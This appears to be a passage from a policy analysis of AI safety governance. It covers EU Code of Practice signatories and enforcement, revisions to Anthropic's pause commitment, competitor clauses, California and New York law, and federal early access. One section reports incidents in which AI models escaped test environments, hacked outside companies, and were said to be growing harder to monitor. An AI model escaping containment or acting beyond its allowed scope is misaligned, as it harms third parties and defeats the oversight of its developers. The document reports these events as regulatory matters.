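*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories. Eight are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER. At least nine come from EU countries: Mistral, Pleias, LINAGORA, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn and Dweve. The other four are Cohere, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

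The list has become shorter since 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. Many of the remaining companies are small. Few companies build models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably does not apply to these small signatories, and signing it requires little of them.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta was thus objecting to how the code interpreted the Act, and it was still bound by the Act without signing.

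xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency by other means.

The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are also missing from the list, but none is known to have publicly refused, as Meta did, or to have explained its absence. They may object to the code, see no benefit in it, or do too little business in the EU for it to matter.

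### Home country, size and EU business

We cannot tell from the signatories alone which kinds of company were more likely to sign, because there is no complete list of companies that could have signed. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are a rough comparison group, since all had already agreed to a voluntary safety scheme. The table includes xAI among the signatories because it signed the safety chapter.

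| Home country | Signed the safety chapter | Did not sign | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection, Magic, Meta, Nvidia | 7 of 11 |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | None | Naver, Samsung | 0 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | None | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | None | 1 of 1 |
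| France | Mistral | None | 1 of 1 |

American companies were again more likely to take part. Seven of the 11 signed, compared with two of the nine others. With so few companies, the difference could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). Size made little difference. Four of the seven companies with annual revenues above about $50 billion signed, as did five of the 13 smaller ones.

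Business in the EU is a more plausible explanation, though companies rarely publish what they earn there from AI models. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft sell AI to European businesses through their cloud services, and those customers want to know that a model is legal to use. Nvidia and Samsung also sell a great deal in Europe, but mostly hardware. Several of the others may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU, in which case they had no duty to meet and no reason to sign.

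Meta does not fit this explanation well, because it earns almost a quarter of its revenue in Europe. But most of that revenue comes from advertising, so Meta has less need than a cloud company to reassure European buyers about its models.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement was to begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

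- demand information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and its source code;
- request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can also be fined solely for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

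Accounts differ on whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. The Next Web lists this among its powers, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. The wording of the Act largely explains the disagreement. The Commission can request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a provider that refuses, but it relies on the provider to carry out the withdrawal. If people have already downloaded the model, even a cooperative provider cannot get those copies back.

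The Commission may also hesitate to use its strongest powers against American companies. After it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

### How companies have been treated

Even before August, the prospect of these powers seems to have mattered more than signing the code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it, but they responded differently when European officials worried about the hacking abilities of new models. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to share the model.

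On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered security, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

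The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions, so the choice depended on a company's earlier cooperation, whether or not it had signed the code. Signatories may well have received fewer requests, since the code brings them into regular contact with the AI Office, but we can't check this without a list of recipients.

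Providers that don't sign the code still have to meet much the same standard. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to sign the code or comply with "its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so this reading is informed, though not official. If it is right, Meta has gained little by refusing to sign, because the Office will compare Meta's practices with the code anyway.

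### The reported investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public disclosures.

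The Commission's response became more formal over the following months:

- By mid-October, it had sent both companies formal requests for information. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts from a Euronews report.
- In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had asked for more. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.
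- On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The Commission had not confirmed this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Signing the code evidently did not protect the two companies from scrutiny. Nothing suggests that signing caused the scrutiny either, since the Commission was responding to the incidents. No comparable incident is publicly known at a company that did not sign, so we cannot tell whether the Commission would have treated such a company more harshly.

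### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The incidents fall between these two cases, because the companies meant to test the models in isolation but the models reached real systems.

Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally, as in these tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption cannot cover them, because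 an agent operating in the real world is no longer in a controlled test.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code offers some support for this argument, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including "during development that occurs before" it goes on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore accepted a principle that covers testing. But since the code cannot extend the Act, they could still argue that failing to follow it is not an offence. The exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market, so the two cases could end differently if any of the Claude models was already on sale.

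### A route to compliance or a voluntary label?

Supporters value the code mainly because it turns briefly worded legal duties into a procedure that companies can follow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the safety chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Virkkunen called signing "a clear, collaborative route to compliance". The code helps companies that would otherwise have to guess what the Commission considers an adequate evaluation.

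On a sceptical view, the code is voluntary only as a method of compliance, because a company that declines to sign must still assess systemic risks. The list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of what companies would do without a law. British councils wrote their LA21 strategies before they had a legal duty to plan, whereas the AI Act was already in force when the first companies signed the code.

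The code still affects what the law requires in practice, which is why its content was disputed. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that in the last draft, assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Meta, by contrast, complained that the code went further than the Act.

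Both views assume that somebody can check what companies report. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked for more capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. Shortly before enforcement began, about 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe.

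## The United States in 2025 and 2026: company pledges revised and partly replaced by rules

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it replaced this with a promise that depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written into their own frameworks that they might do less if their rivals did. Nine months after the change, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway.

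Some voluntary practices have become law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to pause. The federal government asks companies to voluntarily provide early access to new models, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

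### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level matched a set of dangerous abilities with required safeguards. For example, a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3 safeguards, including security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights.

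If the company could not meet the level its models required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the new policy, calls this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. According to a footnote, if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

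In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still said "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", but it included an exception. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

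The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | If a competitor had weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety level its models called for | No change |
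| May 2025 | During training, until ASL-3 security was in place | It might lower its own required safeguards |
| February 2026 | If it had a significant lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and it did not | No promise to delay |

Both conditions in the last version concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Neither condition is likely to be met often, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and the second condition fails if even one close competitor has weak safeguards.

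Anthropic had loosened smaller promises earlier. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but when it activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy only named the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and left the safeguards to a future update. That policy also excluded theft by "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that process the model weights, from the scope of ASL-3 security.

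### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

1. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
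2. Governments had acted slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The policy also makes a collective action argument. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

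Unclear test results are a weak reason for dropping the pause, because the 2025 policy already covered them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to apply safeguards as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic's actual complaint is that uncertain results did not persuade other companies or governments to act, which was a separate purpose of the thresholds.

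The third reason is stronger. A promise to meet an impossible standard before continuing is in effect a promise to stop, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on has little reason to keep it. But a pause was supposed to apply in exactly the case where a company could build a model but not secure it. The 2023 footnote had also considered competition and rejected it as an excuse. By 2026, the higher safety levels were closer and the government action Anthropic had hoped for had not come.

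Anthropic also lists successes under the old policy. It says that having to meet ASL-3 led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. These are the company's own judgements, but METR's list of published frameworks supports the second claim.

### What Anthropic promises now

The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic says these goals "are not hard commitments" but that it will grade its progress in public. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly available models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

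An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous.

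A non-binding goal can still produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find more ways around its own safeguards than all participants in its public reward scheme combined. It said it had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the January 2027 deadline, but completed the goal in October 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic chose this test and judged the result, and the goal was probably easier to reach than one requiring it to hold back a product.

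The policy also changes often. Anthropic issued four versions in the twenty months to May 2025, and five between February and July 2026, according to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now in force. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for models that automate AI research and for those that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes quickly, and the company publishes a marked-up copy showing each change. But outsiders checking whether Anthropic kept its word must first find out which version applied at the time.

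Even the meaning of "catastrophic" has changed. In 2023 it meant, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The February 2026 policy gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, which suggests that harm must now be more severe to qualify.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

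OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current policy. It applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model, and OpenAI must say publicly that it is using the clause. Anthropic has made no promise to delay outside the two conditions, so it no longer needs a rival to act first.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) said that the company's adoption of the measures described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, from the same month, had a similar effect because of how it defined risk. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model that added nothing to what people could already do with existing tools would not trigger this commitment.

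These clauses may make a framework more credible, because few people would expect a company to hold back indefinitely while its rivals sold more dangerous products. But they also weaken it. If every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all. OpenAI's conditions limit this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

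On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company trades on its reputation for safety although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin 2026) reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause.

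It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but less fair to say it did so quietly, since it announced the February version in a public post and conceded there which parts of its plan had failed.

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories disagree widely about AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. These two would be unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have promised instead. Some signatories also have commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company.

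The criticism did not visibly deter investors, and the policy revision did not prevent a successful share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Nobody can say how much it would have raised without the statement or under the old policy.

### The training run Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on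 more capable models to alignment and related projects.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Smaller-scale research continues.

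These steps went beyond what the February policy had promised. Amodei described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic was probably not far enough ahead to meet the policy's first condition for a delay. There is also no sign that it acted because all its rivals had stronger safeguards. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise but continued the practice, like the cities that left ICLEI and kept up their climate work. Without the promise, it can now end a delay whenever it likes without breaking its word.

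*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position, but its effect on the world's exposure to dangerous AI is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks.

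The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so its precision is limited. It also covers only the training delay, not the pause in releases or the transfer of staff. Still, we would expect a small number if other companies keep working and Anthropic's own research continues. The estimate supports Anthropic's argument that one company can achieve little by pausing alone, though pausing could also matter as an example to others.

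*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies on that second effect, arguing that good practice at one company spreads because rivals compete for the same staff and customers. Amodei tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is an anecdote from someone with an obvious interest in the conclusion. Amodei doesn't think example is enough, and the essay also proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

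### What California and New York require

State law already covers part of the first element. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which also had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

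- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year;
- publish any significant change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments;
- regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

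The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

The RAISE Act covers much the same companies and also requires them to publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

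The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both are far below the EU's maximum. Anthropic, whose share sale raised $81 billion, is probably deterred more by the risk of publicly breaking the law than by the fine.

### What became compulsory and what did not

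*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The table compares several practices that companies had adopted voluntarily with what SB 53 now requires.

| Voluntary practice | Required by SB 53 | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Where to set its risk thresholds |
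| Following the framework | Yes | When to revise it |
| Reporting on each new model | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Which tests to run |
| Using outside evaluators | Only disclosure of their role | Whether to use any |
| Protecting model weights | A description in the framework | How strong the protection should be |
| Pausing training or release | No | Whether and when to pause |

The most important change, shown in the second row, is that a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law in California, whereas under the Seoul commitments it faced only criticism. But because the company writes the framework, it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. A vague framework is hard to violate, and the commitments in the 2025 frameworks were often vague already.

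Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses state law, and the company says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy belong elsewhere. As a result, Anthropic can make ambitious statements in the voluntary policy without making each one a legal duty, and breaking a promise in that policy might not violate SB 53. The law does, however, separately prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

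The collective action argument, which Anthropic's policy sets out at length, is a better-supported explanation for the February revision than SB 53. The law may have encouraged the revision, since it had taken effect less than two months earlier and a company has more reason to remove a promise it may be unable to keep once regulators are reading its documents. But Anthropic does not give this as a reason, and the separate compliance framework would have reduced the problem anyway.

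### Capable models below the compute threshold

The 10^26 threshold may leave out many of the models the laws were meant to cover. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities.

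This probably does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan said only that most of the 2026 models were below it. If any Claude model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic must still publish a framework and follow it.

The consequences are greater for individual models, because the duty to publish a report on release applies only to new models above the training-compute threshold. It may not have applied to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports cover every model it offers publicly. For models below the threshold, the voluntary policy therefore requires more reporting than the law does, but Anthropic could narrow it at any time.

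The exact number of models affected is uncertain, because SB 53 counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, and Kaplan may have counted differently. A competitor that needs more computing power to reach the same capabilities would have more of its models covered. The law could therefore require more reporting from a less efficient developer than from a more advanced one.

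A lower threshold would help for a while. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a model that used 5 × 10^25, which California's definition excludes. But as algorithms improve, capable models will fall below that number too, and a lower threshold covers many older and weaker models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

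Defining coverage by what a model can do would avoid this problem, but capabilities can be hard to measure. Anthropic stopped treating some of its capability thresholds as firm triggers partly because it could not tell whether its models had crossed them. Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a company can count its arithmetic operations fairly precisely, even though compute is an increasingly poor measure of danger.

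### Early access for the federal government

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so in principle a company can decline and still release its model.

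On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts both events and argues that the result is licensing in practice.

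The argument is persuasive because a developer deciding whether to offer early access knows that the government can take a model off the market after release. Withdrawing a product that customers already depend on would hurt the company far more than waiting 30 days. It would therefore have good reason to submit its model and wait for signs of approval, even though no rule requires it.

The order's denial is still accurate in a narrow legal sense. Under an ordinary licensing system, releasing a model without permission would itself be an offence. Here the government has to act against a particular model, using powers that Congress granted for another purpose, and a company could challenge that decision in court. Two cases are also little evidence of a system, and in one of them the company complied with a request.

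An informal system may be worse for developers than a formal one, because a licensing law would normally specify which models need a licence, what standard they have to meet and how long the decision may take. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that by early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. So outsiders could not tell whether the government treated companies alike, or what a model had to do to pass.

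### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. Amodei says the accord also recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access.

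Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may understate the external audits, which could be stricter than anything in the Biden administration's 2023 commitments if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, a company that skips an audit breaks a promise rather than a law, but the government can still restrict its products by other means, as Anthropic learned in June.

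## Which causes of adoption carry over from municipalities to AI developers

Of the causes of adoption, the expectation of a binding rule best fits the record of AI developers, though the evidence for it comes more from research on companies than from LA21. Organizations that spread methods among adopters probably matter too. Size was the best predictor of adoption among municipalities, but it does little to explain which AI developers published a safety framework.

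Municipalities are a better guide to why AI developers write safety plans than to whether they follow them. A municipality seldom lost anything to its neighbours by having an LA21 plan, but a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival. Chemical companies and factories are more like AI developers in this respect, and researchers have studied their voluntary environmental programmes since the 1990s. Most found small effects or none, and in one well-known programme members polluted more than similar companies outside it.

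### Six causes and the AI record

A council resolution on LA21 corresponds most closely to a company's signature, but nobody has a list of the AI developers that could have signed at Seoul and did not. The table therefore compares the 20 signers by whether they later published a framework. Publishing is already a step in carrying out the commitment, so a cause that predicted council resolutions well might not predict which signers published.

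| Cause | Prediction for AI developers | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Larger companies publish more often | Poor |
| Support from government | Companies publish where their government helps | Hardly tested |
| Transfer agencies and networks | Companies that share methods publish more and better frameworks | Good, but the cause is unclear |
| Political leaning | Companies follow their leaders' convictions or the party in power | Poor |
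| Earlier adopters | Each framework makes the next more likely | Only at first |
| Threat of law | Companies do more when they expect a binding rule | Fairly good |

### Capacity and government support

In Germany and the Basque Country, nearly every large municipality adopted LA21, probably because it could spare staff for the work. Every company that signed the Seoul commitments can also spare the staff, and revenue made little difference to whether a company published a framework.

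The two patterns are compatible if capacity matters only up to a certain level and all AI developers have passed it. But then capacity cannot explain why eight signers had published nothing by December 2025. It may have more influence on what a framework contains, because tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities take skilled staff and a lot of computing time. In METR's comparison, four of the five largest companies with a framework include such tests, compared with three of the seven smaller ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but 12 frameworks are too few to confirm the effect.

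Higher levels of government raised LA21 adoption by supplying money, staff and methods. Echebarria and colleagues cite research from the Netherlands, France, Ireland and Italy in which funding mattered even when it covered only a small part of a project's cost. AI developers mostly received an invitation rather than this kind of support, and hosting a summit did not ensure that a country's own developers published a framework.

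This is a poor test of government support because governments offered so little. Small grants would not sway these companies, but governments could give them classified information about likely attackers, help with security, or clarity about what the law requires. The EU code of practice offers legal clarity, and 21 companies have signed it in full. China's three signers also fit the municipal pattern, since they published no framework but joined the domestic commitments that their industry ministry backed.

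### Who spreads safety methods among AI developers

Thuringia's transfer agency and regional offices are the best explanation for its lead over neighbouring Saxony-Anhalt. AI developers have no single body of this kind, but several organisations do parts of the work:

- The Frontier Model Forum is the closest to an association of municipalities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. Unlike Germany's transfer agencies, which advised municipalities of every size, it is an association for companies that build frontier models.
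- METR, besides giving companies drafts and advice, sets extracts from the published frameworks side by side, so a company writing its first one can see how 12 others handled each point.
- Government AI institutes mainly test models and develop ways of testing them. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use in 2024. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work.
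- The European Commission's code of practice can serve as a manual, because it sets out the steps of assessing a model's risks. A company can follow it without signing.

Forum members published frameworks more often than other signers, and their frameworks are also more complete. METR's comparison of 12 frameworks includes five elements that at least three of them lack: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests of full capabilities, and a schedule for evaluations. Counting each element once per framework, the six frameworks from companies that belonged to the Forum in 2024 contain 29 of a possible 30, and the other six contain 13 of 30.

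The gap is large, but it partly reflects how METR made the list. METR first described these elements in August 2024, when it had only three frameworks to compare, and all three came from Forum members. Companies that work similarly would do well on such a list. The Forum's founders might also have written fuller frameworks even without the Forum.

METR's influence is even harder to measure because its material was available to all 20 signers. The Basque network likewise covered a whole region. Help this widely available may explain why the practice spread at all, but it cannot explain why Cohere published a framework and Mistral did not.

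Portugal's experience suggests that help with writing a plan does not ensure that anyone carries it out. Most Portuguese LA21 processes stalled, often when the consultants' contracts ended. AI developers employ their own safety staff, so they are more likely to stall because managers reassign those staff than because outside help ends.

### Politics and earlier adopters

The municipal evidence on politics was inconsistent. Left-wing councils were more active in Sweden, and Republican-leaning cities were more likely to leave ICLEI, but a study across the EU found little political effect. *Municipal Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Duma, 2022) found that membership in Sweden's network of eco-municipalities depended on environmental awareness, education, local industry, whether a municipality was urban or rural, and how vulnerable it was to environmental damage, measured by distance from the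 coast.

A company has no ruling party, and the nearest equivalents, its leaders' convictions and its home government's politics, don't predict much. Zhipu published no framework although its chief executive favoured a ban on superintelligence, and American companies have made commitments under both Biden and Trump. Safety commitments have so far avoided the partisan split that damaged ICLEI in the United States. That could change, since ICLEI membership was also uncontroversial for years before activists campaigned against it.

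Duma's result on vulnerability may carry over better than the results on political party. The Forum's members build many of the most capable models, so they have more to lose than most developers from a serious accident or a hostile law.

The evidence from Portugal that each adoption makes the next more likely is weak, and so is the evidence from AI developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks soon after Anthropic, but most of the others published around the Seoul deadline. Publication then stopped, although there were more frameworks to copy than ever, so the deadline explains the timing better than imitation does.

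The frameworks' contents show clearer signs of imitation. All 12 frameworks except Cohere's name biological or chemical weapons as a risk, though companies worried about the same dangers might have named them independently. Any copying was also incomplete. All three frameworks that METR examined in August 2024 had capability thresholds, but only six of the nine later ones do.

Developers can also copy one another's exceptions, such as clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards if competitors' safeguards are weaker. A developer that relaxes its safeguards puts pressure on every careful rival, whereas a council that abandoned LA21 did not make it more expensive for its neighbours to continue.

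### Threat of law

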